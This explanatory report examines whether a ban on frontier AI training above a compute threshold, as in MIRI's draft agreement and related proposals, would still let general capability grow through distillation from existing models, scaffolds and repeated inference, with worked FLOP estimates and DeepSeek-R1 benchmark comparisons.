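# Whether a ban on frontier AI training would stop general capability from accumulating by other routes

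## What a ban on frontier training stops and what it leaves running

A frontier-training ban prohibits anyone from training an AI model above a stated limit, usually an amount of computation. Researchers and campaigners have drafted such rules since at least 2023, mostly because they expect AI systems far more capable than people to escape human control. They usually state the limit in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs while it trains or runs a model. The idea is attractive in practice because developers need thousands of specialised chips to reach the highest counts, and governments can find chips far more easily than software.

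Some of these proposals aim to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system, or a group of systems acting as one, that can perform any task people can routinely perform. Others aim to prevent the superintelligence that might follow. The number of operations used in training is only a proxy for either. Without a giant training run, people can also make AI more capable by training a second model on the answers of a first, giving a finished model tools and more time, or joining specialised systems together. Whether these routes could together produce AGI under a ban depends first on what the ban covers.

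### Making a model and using it

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts the weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the program works through an enormous body of text in batches, and after each one an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The unit of text is the token, a word or a piece of one.

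Post-training is any later training that changes a pretrained model's weights. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem repeatedly and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to the attempts that passed a check.

Inference is running a model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. Every chatbot reply is inference, and so is every step an AI agent takes while working on a task for hours. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open weights"), and once copies are on thousands of private machines, nobody can in practice recall them.

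Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. A scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that let it do work with many steps. For example, a scaffold might run a program the model has just written, feed back the error message and prompt the model for a correction. Distillation counts as training because it changes the student's weights, whereas a scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged.

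Researchers compare such improvements with plain scaling by using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training computation would have to rise to produce the same improvement. Suppose a scaffold raises a model's test score to that of a model trained with five times the computation. The gain is 5 for that model on that test, but it might be 1.2 or 50 on another test. If a regulator capped training at 10^24 FLOP, a model trained at the cap and given this scaffold would perform on the first test like a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

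### The size of a 10^24 FLOP run

For the usual kind of language model a short formula gives the computation that training takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working back through the model to find how each weight should change takes about twice as much, or 4 more FLOP per parameter. The formula leaves out some of the computation on long texts. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N counts only the weights in use.

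Many combinations of N and D give the same C. A rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022 puts the most efficient mix at about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N the formula becomes C ≈ 120N², and a limit of 10^24 FLOP gives

N ≈ √(10^24 / 120) ≈ 9.1 × 10^10

or about 91 billion parameters, with about 1.8 trillion tokens of text. A developer under the cap need not follow the rule of thumb. The same budget also trains a model of 10 billion parameters on roughly 17 trillion tokens, which is less efficient as training but leaves a model that costs a ninth as much to run.

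Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters. Running the 91-billion-parameter model with another 10^24 FLOP would therefore process about 5.5 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. A cap on training would not limit this use of compute, however often it was repeated.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed text of a ban comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China whose members prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP must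 be reported in advance, approved by inspectors and monitored. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. The same thresholds appear in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It as part of the online companion to a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and afterwards it may be too late. They count operations as a proxy because a regulator can measure computation in advance.

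MIRI published its reasons for the particular numbers on 18 November 2025, alongside the draft. Its starting point is that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. The best forecasting tool, the "scaling laws" that Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020, relates pretraining computation to a model's error in predicting text. MIRI points out that somebody would still have to connect that error to real-world abilities, and that the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but these have changed. So the team deliberately chose a low number, reasoning that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake.

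In mid-2025 the limit of 10^24 FLOP was slightly below the computation used to train several near-frontier models, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP), and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI (about 5 × 10^24). A training run at the limit cost around a million dollars. The team wanted a margin because it expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, and better methods would make more capable models possible with 10^24 FLOP in that time. It also describes the choice as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods available at the time. The team did not derive the figure from an experiment and is willing to change it.

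The lower limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. Many of them were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and have public weights, so Scher and colleagues try to prevent only large modifications to them, not their use. The limit still allows substantial changes. By the 6ND formula, 10^23 FLOP is enough to fine-tune a 91-billion-parameter model on about 180 billion tokens, which is a tenth of its pretraining text and equivalent to more than a million books.

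Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of hardware, would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not cross the threshold by accident, and models of that size have so far looked harmless. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The draft agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines by whether a system could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before there is AGI that can do AI research, because such AGI might produce superintelligence quickly. But the agreement could allow a group of systems that could do most office work but not run an AI laboratory, which would be a large step towards AGI, without failing on its own terms.

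### Two other caps

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and would regulate, but not prohibit, training between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. Miotti briefly justifies the ceiling by using training computation as a proxy for capability, which he acknowledges is imperfect. The parties would review the ceiling at least once a year because better algorithms, and even new ways of prompting, will reduce the computation needed for dangerous systems.

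The treaty goes much further than MIRI's in another respect. States would have to prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the ceiling, as well as their development. They would also have to prohibit AGI by name, at any level of computation. On paper, this closes most of the routes that a cap on training alone leaves open, since AGI assembled from small legal parts would still be illegal. To enforce it, though, a state would have to recognise AGI when it appears and take downloaded weights away from everyone who has them.

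Aguirre (2025) proposes far higher limits in *Chapter 8* of the online essay *Keep The Future Human*. He would cap the total computation that goes into any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed of running a system at 10^20 FLOP per second. The cap on total computation would not have stopped any model trained by early 2025, because all of them used less. He offers it as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and as a starting point, to be adjusted as people learn how ability grows with computation.

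Aguirre's speed limit applies to a whole system of connected networks and software, so it covers scaffolds and assemblies of models. But the limit, 10^20 FLOP per second, is very loose. By his own conversion, 10^18 FLOP per second is about 1,000 H100s running inference, so the limit allows about 100,000. At that rate, a 91-billion-parameter model could in theory process some 550 million tokens a second, roughly what a hundred million people read in the same time. Aguirre thinks a limit on computation is unlikely to prevent AGI unless it is quite low, and he relies instead on strict legal liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability.

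| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Lower tier | Models that already exist | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | Remain in use | No cap |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP; AGI at any size | Regulation above 10^21 FLOP | Illegal to own or use above the cap | Illegal above the cap |
| Keep The Future Human | 10^27 FLOP, counting operation too | Reporting above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Remain in use | At most 10^20 FLOP/s |

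### What keeps running

If everyone obeyed the MIRI draft as it stands, nobody would train a larger model and the frontier of pretraining would stop advancing, but quite a lot of other work would continue.

Models that have already been trained stay in service. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 lists about 30 above 10^25 as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. Many of the models above 10^24 have open weights, so no version of the ban could recall them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing closed weights from American companies, and a stolen copy is as hard to retrieve as a published one.

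Inference on these models would continue without a cap, though large clusters of chips would be subject to inspection. People would also be allowed to keep using and improving scaffolds, because the draft's list of methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, and gives prompting as the example. Scher and colleagues accept that this approach works only while no existing model is dangerous to run. Once one is, they write, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means.

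The ban also lets anyone run any number of small training jobs, below 10^22 FLOP, and larger ones up to 10^24 with approval and approved techniques. By the formula, a job in the unsupervised tier could train a model of about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. A student model that learns from a much larger teacher can be trained within that limit, and the teacher was trained before the ban. Whoever writes the counting rules will have to decide whether the teacher's training compute should count toward the student's total.

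The draft deliberately permits narrow systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and its technical body may even authorise training runs above 10^24 FLOP for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine. Nobody needs permission to connect a dozen such systems to a language model that assigns them work.

The ban does restrict one of these supplies. Without new frontier models there are no better teachers to distil from, though the existing teachers remain as capable as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, count on this effect even for purely domestic rules, because if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less capable models to distil from.

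### Why the starting date matters

The ban freezes everything on that list at whatever level it has reached on the first day. The 10^24 figure and the judgement behind it date from 2025. In November of that year, MIRI held that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It cited anecdotal evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI development inside the companies, and thought it plausible that AI could carry out frontier research on its own within a couple of years.

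A year later, the companies were treating their own models differently. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. At the end of November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks for similar reasons. He also suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. That proposal makes little sense unless models already do a meaningful share of the work of building their successors.

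Company announcements are imperfect evidence of capability. A pause can reflect weak security as much as a strong model, and warning that a product is almost too powerful can help advertise it. Still, a pause costs money and gives rivals time, and OpenAI cited that cost when it asked for common standards, so these actions are stronger evidence than the 2025 forecasts were.

If the MIRI draft had taken effect in November 2025, the strongest systems left running would have been those of that autumn, and Astra, OpenAI's frontier model of September 2026, would almost certainly have been illegal to train. A ban with the same limits that began in December 2026 would leave Astra in service. People could still use it in any scaffold and, unless OpenAI prevented it, to train smaller models. The permitted training runs would also produce more capable models, since on MIRI's figures the computation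 needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would suffice if governments implemented it at once, but warned that the technical situation could deteriorate with delay. December 2026 already falls inside the one-to-two-year window for which they built in a margin.

### Government action to December 2026

No government appears to have adopted such a cap by the start of December 2026. As a reader of MIRI's post pointed out, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 do set computation thresholds, at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. These determine which developers have extra safety duties, but neither law bans training above its threshold. Both thresholds are well above MIRI's proposed limit.

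In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. In September, Miotti (2026) called on governments to do the same in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The midterm elections produced a Congress more inclined to legislate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But the president opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which Wiblin expects to be pretty hard.

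Some newer proposals do not use training compute as the yardstick. On 30 November OpenAI suggested industry-wide thresholds based on measured performance, including perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The advantage over a FLOP cap is that such a threshold would apply to a model however little compute its training used. But perplexity is just another way of expressing prediction error, which MIRI considers meaningless until someone ties it to real abilities. It also measures only the bare model, so it would not reflect any capability that a scaffold adds.

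### Where the proposals disagree

The most optimistic case for a ban rests on the view that new general capability depends on very large training runs. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, from October 2026, members of a research group argue for a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. They think going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, far too many to hide, so the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their plan also expands the supply of inference while it freezes training. If scaffolds and long running times turn out to add a great deal to a fixed model, a hardwired pause would speed up capability gains by that route.

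Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on computation is not enough by itself, because capability also grows with better algorithms, and limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. The most controversial part of their draft therefore prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A sudden advance worries them more than the steady trend because it could come with little warning. Their examples are innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning. Research on prompting and scaffolds, which does not change a model's weights, fits awkwardly into the prohibition even though it could produce such an advance.

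Sceptics argue that the routes left open are enough for AGI to arrive anyway. Aguirre comes close to this view when he doubts that any cap would prevent AGI unless it were very low. One reader of MIRI's post went much further and thought superintelligence could be built with 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. If so, no cap on training could be enforced. He gave no evidence for the number, and nothing trained at that scale comes near superintelligence. Scher and colleagues at MIRI are more measured, but they acknowledge that their plan may rely too heavily on capability continuing to require huge training runs. They see early signs of a change in OpenAI's o-series, the models with which the company began using more computation at inference to get better answers.

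## Distillation from models that already exist

A ban on frontier training leaves existing models in service, and anyone who can run or query one can train another model on its output. The new model (the student) can be much smaller than the original (the teacher), and its training can stay far below the limits in the MIRI draft. If a student can get most of a frontier model's ability with a thousandth of the computation, a cap on training does little to control who has that ability. The cap might still keep the highest level of capability from rising, as long as students don't surpass their teachers.

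### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer runs the teacher on a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems, and records its output. The record may contain just the final answers, or it may also include the reasoning traces, the long working that some models write before they answer, or the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. The developer then trains the student to reproduce the record.

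Matching probabilities is the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015. At each position in a text, a language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that actually came next. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log q(x)

where q(x) is the probability the model gave to the correct token x. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the distillation loss as

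loss = −τ² × Σ p(a) log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's. The developer divides both models' raw scores by τ, the "temperature", before computing these probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives 90% to Canberra, 8% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne, while the student gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The loss at a temperature of 1 is 0.602. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the loss would fall to its minimum of 0.375. The difference, 0.227, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The student would learn only that Canberra came next if it trained on plain text, but it also learns from the teacher's probabilities that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. Hinton called this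 sort of information "dark knowledge".

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens count for more. At τ = 2 the teacher's probabilities become 69%, 21% and 10%, and the factor τ² keeps the weight updates at about the same size. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, so raising the temperature may not matter much for language models. Researchers still disagree about why distillation works, and some think the teacher's probabilities mainly smooth out noise in the data.

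To match probabilities, a developer needs a student with the same vocabulary as the teacher, and the teacher's raw scores, which usually means having the teacher's weights. Training on sampled text requires neither, so it works through any chatbot's ordinary interface. The developer collects what the teacher writes and trains the student on it with the ordinary loss, as if a person had written it. With enough samples, both methods push the student towards the same target, because a teacher that gives "Canberra" a 90% probability will write it nine times in ten. But each sampled token carries much less information than a full set of probabilities. Training on sampled text is what most people in the industry now mean by "distillation", although Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that, strictly speaking, the term doesn't cover it.

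A student model trained only on its teacher's text has trouble when it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade each token by the probability it would have given that token at that point. Training then makes the student less likely to write tokens with low grades. Agarwal and colleagues published a general version for language models in 2023. The "knowledge distillation" directory on the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2025 version by Lu as "DAgger for LLMs", after an older method in which an expert corrects an imitator in the situations that the imitator's own actions lead to. The teacher has to supply probabilities for text it did not write, so the method is easiest with open weights.

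### The DeepSeek-R1 comparison

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes long reasoning traces. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason as well by reinforcement learning alone as it could from a teacher. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, both ways.

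In the reinforcement learning run, the model worked on mathematics, coding and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. At each step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million attempts.

For the distillation run, the team fine-tuned the same base model on 804,745 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning traces, which the team produced by running an intermediate version of R1 several times on each problem and keeping only the correct responses. The other samples covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and came partly from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model. The team trained the student model on text, not token probabilities (a footnote in Epoch AI's analysis is wrong about this), and did no reinforcement learning afterward.

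| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The scores are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

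The 32B student outscored the model trained by reinforcement learning alone on all four tests. Distillation closed 78% of the gap between that model and the teacher on AIME, but only 43% on GPQA. Even the 7B student beat the much larger reinforcement-learning model on both mathematics tests.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes, so a model that hardly ever solves hard problems gives the algorithm little to reinforce. When Guo and colleagues tried the method on a 7B model and a 16B model early in the project, neither improved meaningfully on AIME. The teacher's traces supply worked solutions that the small model would rarely have found.

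This is one experiment by the company that made the teacher, and the two runs used different amounts of computation. A better reinforcement learning method might narrow the gap. The comparison also understates what a student can reach, since the team expects reinforcement learning after distillation to improve the students substantially.

### What the student cost

In round numbers, 800,000 samples of 5,000 tokens make 4 billion tokens, and two passes over them make 8 billion. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives

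C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The samples in fact averaged 5,355 tokens and the team made two to three passes over them, so training took between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is at most a quarter of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft, and at most a fortieth of the draft's limit on post-training. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and such a cluster could complete the training in a day or two. Generating the samples took DeepSeek about 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at the rental price the team assumes.

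The base model was a different matter. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts the pretraining data for the series at 18 trillion tokens. If the 32B model saw all of it, its pretraining took

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

or 1,400 to 2,000 times as much as the distillation. Scher and colleagues put R1 itself at about 4 × 10^24. So the cheap step joined two expensive models, and nobody could have trained either of them under a ceiling of 10^24.

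Older models also contributed to the pretraining data of both Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write part of Qwen2.5's pretraining text. DeepSeek pretrained V3 only on web pages and e-books, but found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. Pretraining on the web therefore now involves a little distillation, and a ban would not remove the model-written text already there.

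If a ban started now, developers could still build on existing base models such as Qwen2.5-32B, which has public weights and a permissive licence. A developer without access to existing base models could still make some progress by pretraining a 7B model on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft would permit this with approval and monitoring. The 7B student in the table solved over half of the AIME problems, although its base model had also had extra mathematical training.

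### Copying style and copying ability

Two years before R1, imitation looked much less useful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied open models fine-tuned on the output of commercial ones such as ChatGPT. The fine-tuned models picked up the style and persona and learned to follow instructions. They fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, but crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble noticing. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies could protect their lead by pretraining strong base models, because imitation would not make up for a weak one.

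R1's students clearly learned to solve problems and write code. Several things had changed in the meantime: the base models had trained on far more text, the samples contained every step of the working, and DeepSeek had discarded the traces with wrong answers. Guo and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Still, the newer result fits the older explanation quite well. All the students trained on the same samples, but their AIME scores range from 28.9% to 72.6% depending on the base model. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since a 70B student built on Meta's Llama scored 70.0%, slightly below the 32B one. Guo and colleagues think pretrained models already have considerable potential for reasoning, which the right training brings out. If so, the 800,000 samples mostly taught the students to go step by step, check their work,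 and back up when stuck, which let them use what they had already learned from trillions of tokens.

Little factual knowledge transfers this way, because four billion tokens, most of them mathematics and code, cannot contain much of what a large model has stored about the world. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from the full-size ones, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. The 2023 finding seems to have held up for factual accuracy.

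### When a teacher saves computation

Distillation can also replace ordinary pretraining, with the student learning from the teacher's probabilities on trillions of tokens instead of a few billion. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied when this pays. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's error in predicting text:

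L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's error and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the error the student would have reached by training on the same amount of plain text. The remaining letters are positive constants the team fitted to the experiments. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, bringing its error closer to the teacher's. The square bracket adjusts for how strong the teacher is compared with the student. The formula predicted errors to within about 1%.

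The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's error, L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one with the same error. A better teacher improves the student only up to a point. Past that point the student gets worse, because it has too little capacity to match the teacher's predictions. Researchers call this the capacity gap. So the most capable model left running under a ban isn't necessarily the best teacher for a small student.

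The total computation is roughly

C ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The terms are the cost of training the student, of running the teacher over the student's text, and of training the teacher in the first place. If the developer has to pay all three for the sake of one student, distillation always loses to spending the same total on ordinary pretraining. It wins when a teacher already exists, or has other uses, and the student's budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Given enough data and computation, ordinary pretraining always catches up.

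A compute cap creates the conditions in which distillation works better than training without a teacher, because teachers already exist, many of them free to download, and the cap keeps the student's compute budget small. A developer could use the full 10^24 FLOP to train a student with 30 billion parameters, with DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher. Each token requires 180 billion FLOP for the student and 74 billion for the teacher, which uses 37 billion of its parameters per token. The budget therefore covers 3.9 trillion tokens, compared with 5.6 trillion without a teacher. Distillation is worthwhile if learning from the teacher's probabilities makes up for training on 30% fewer tokens. If the regulator counts only the student's computation, the developer can use the teacher and still train on all 5.6 trillion tokens.

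It is uncertain how far this extends to frontier models. Even training the study's largest model on the most tokens would have taken only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twenty-fifth of MIRI's ceiling. The study also measures only error in predicting text, not abilities. Elsewhere, developers of several model families, including Google's Gemma, reported that distillation in pretraining improved their models, while Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that it made theirs worse.

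### Narrow gains and broad ones

R1's smallest student shows how misleading a single benchmark can be. With 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 28.9% of the AIME competition mathematics problems, while GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, solved 9.3% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 16.0%. But on the science questions of GPQA it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 49.9% and Claude 65.0%. In programming, it was well behind both on LiveCodeBench but had a higher rating than either on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The student was clearly better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics, but these results don't support calling it more capable in general.

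Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computation and progress, ran into the same difficulty in April 2026 when it asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computation can keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation from R1 reduced the pretraining computation needed by several orders of magnitude when judged by MATH, but only several-fold when judged by GPQA.

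For broad ability, Epoch AI relies on rougher evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of that recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation reduces the computation needed across a broad set of tasks several-fold, but less than tenfold. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the teacher's breadth of ability.

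If distillation reduces the compute needed for broad capability fivefold, a model distilled at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would perform about as well as one trained normally with 5 × 10^24, slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1. This doesn't carry over to an arbitrarily good teacher, but it suggests that a legal training run could reproduce much of the capability that frontier models had reached by early 2025.

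Large-scale copying would fit under the other limits too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's output, and says MiniMax used at least 10 million exchanges. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, about 23 times the R1 dataset. Training a 32B model on them once would take 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval under the MIRI draft but is about a fifth of its limit on post-training.

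Epoch AI gives two further reasons why distillation won't let followers catch up with the leaders. The leaders can keep their best models to themselves or sell access only to chosen customers. And reasoning that works across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the training environments and pay for the runs.

At the moment, the leaders also keep moving ahead during the months followers spend training a copy. Under a ban the leaders would stop, and followers would have years to collect samples, try different recipes and close most of the distance to the last legal frontier model. So a ban would probably increase the number of developers with near-frontier systems, even if it stopped the frontier from advancing. This spread would be tolerable if the last frontier models are safe to run, but much less so if the ban comes late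 and they aren't.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

The mathematics of distillation supports the argument that a ban would keep the best models' capability from rising. The loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, including its errors, so the student gets no reward for doing better. None of the distilled students beat R1 on any of the four tests in the table. Guo and colleagues concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

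Busbridge and colleagues did find several students with lower error than their teachers, though. (Their formula doesn't capture this, since it always adds a positive amount to L_T.) They describe it as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong student learns from a weak teacher and surpasses it. This is not much of a threat to a ban, because enough ordinary pretraining would have made the same student at least as good, and the teachers that matter under a ban are mostly stronger than any student a developer could legally train from scratch.

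Selecting from the teacher's answers is more promising. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raises the score to 86.7%, and given 64 attempts at each problem, R1 solves 90% of them at least once. A developer who trains only on the correct attempts therefore gives the student a better target than the teacher's average performance. Identifying those attempts requires a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output is correct, such as a test suite for code. DeepSeek had verifiers for mathematics and programming but no reliable one for writing.

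R1's own development included an experiment of this kind, with two teachers. The team collected correct answers from Dev2, an intermediate version that was strong at reasoning, and added general material from the pipeline behind V3 and some software engineering data. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the mixture to produce the next version, Dev3.

| Test | Dev2 | V3 | Dev3, the student |
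|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 39.2 | 78.1 |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1687 | 1134 | 1746 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 25.6 | 49.6 | 44.8 |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 72.0 | 86.1 | 78.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 55.8 | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 91.9 | 86.5 | 86.4 |

The student scored slightly higher than both teachers on tasks where the team could check answers. Its four-point lead on AIME is about one problem in thirty. It scored between the two teachers on code editing, instruction following and helpfulness, and only matched the weaker one on the Chinese exam questions. All three models share a base, so these results are little evidence about combining teachers with very different knowledge.

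The mixture matters more for generality than for peak performance. Dev3 reasons at least as well as Dev2 on the mathematics and programming tests and is much better at following instructions, so it can do a wider range of work, and AGI is largely a question of range. Dozens of models with different strengths have already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and a developer could in principle distil several of them into one student that is more general than any single teacher. Judging by Dev3, the student would lose some ability in most of the skills that no verifier can check.

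Selection and mixing both work only if some teacher sometimes succeeds. The 90% figure means that R1 failed all 64 attempts at three of the thirty AIME problems, so filtering could not have produced a correct trace for them. A student might still solve one of the three by generalising from the other problems, and a developer could then use that student as the next teacher. But within a single round, most of what a student gains was already in its teachers' output.

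## Scaffolds and longer running of a fixed model

Most of what a student gains from distillation is already in its teachers' output. People can also work on that output directly, without changing any weights, by running a finished model many times on one problem, checking its work as it goes, and giving it tools and a record of what it has done. The MIRI draft permits this and doesn't cap the computation it uses. The gains range from none to very large, depending mostly on the task and on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

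### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But the developer then has 50 answers, of which two or three are right on average, and choosing one at random brings the success rate back to 5%.

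With a perfect verifier, such as a proof checker, the developer gets the full 92%. Most verifiers make mistakes, and even rare mistakes matter when right answers are also rare. If a verifier accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 5% of a model's attempts are correct and a verifier accepts every correct answer, an accepted answer has an 84% chance of being correct when the verifier also accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a 51% chance when it accepts 5% of them. More attempts don't raise these chances, because they also produce more wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

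Real attempts aren't independent either. If R1 had its average 79.8% chance on every AIME problem, it almost certainly wouldn't have failed three problems 64 times each. For problems like these, p is close to zero, so by the formula, more attempts would help little.

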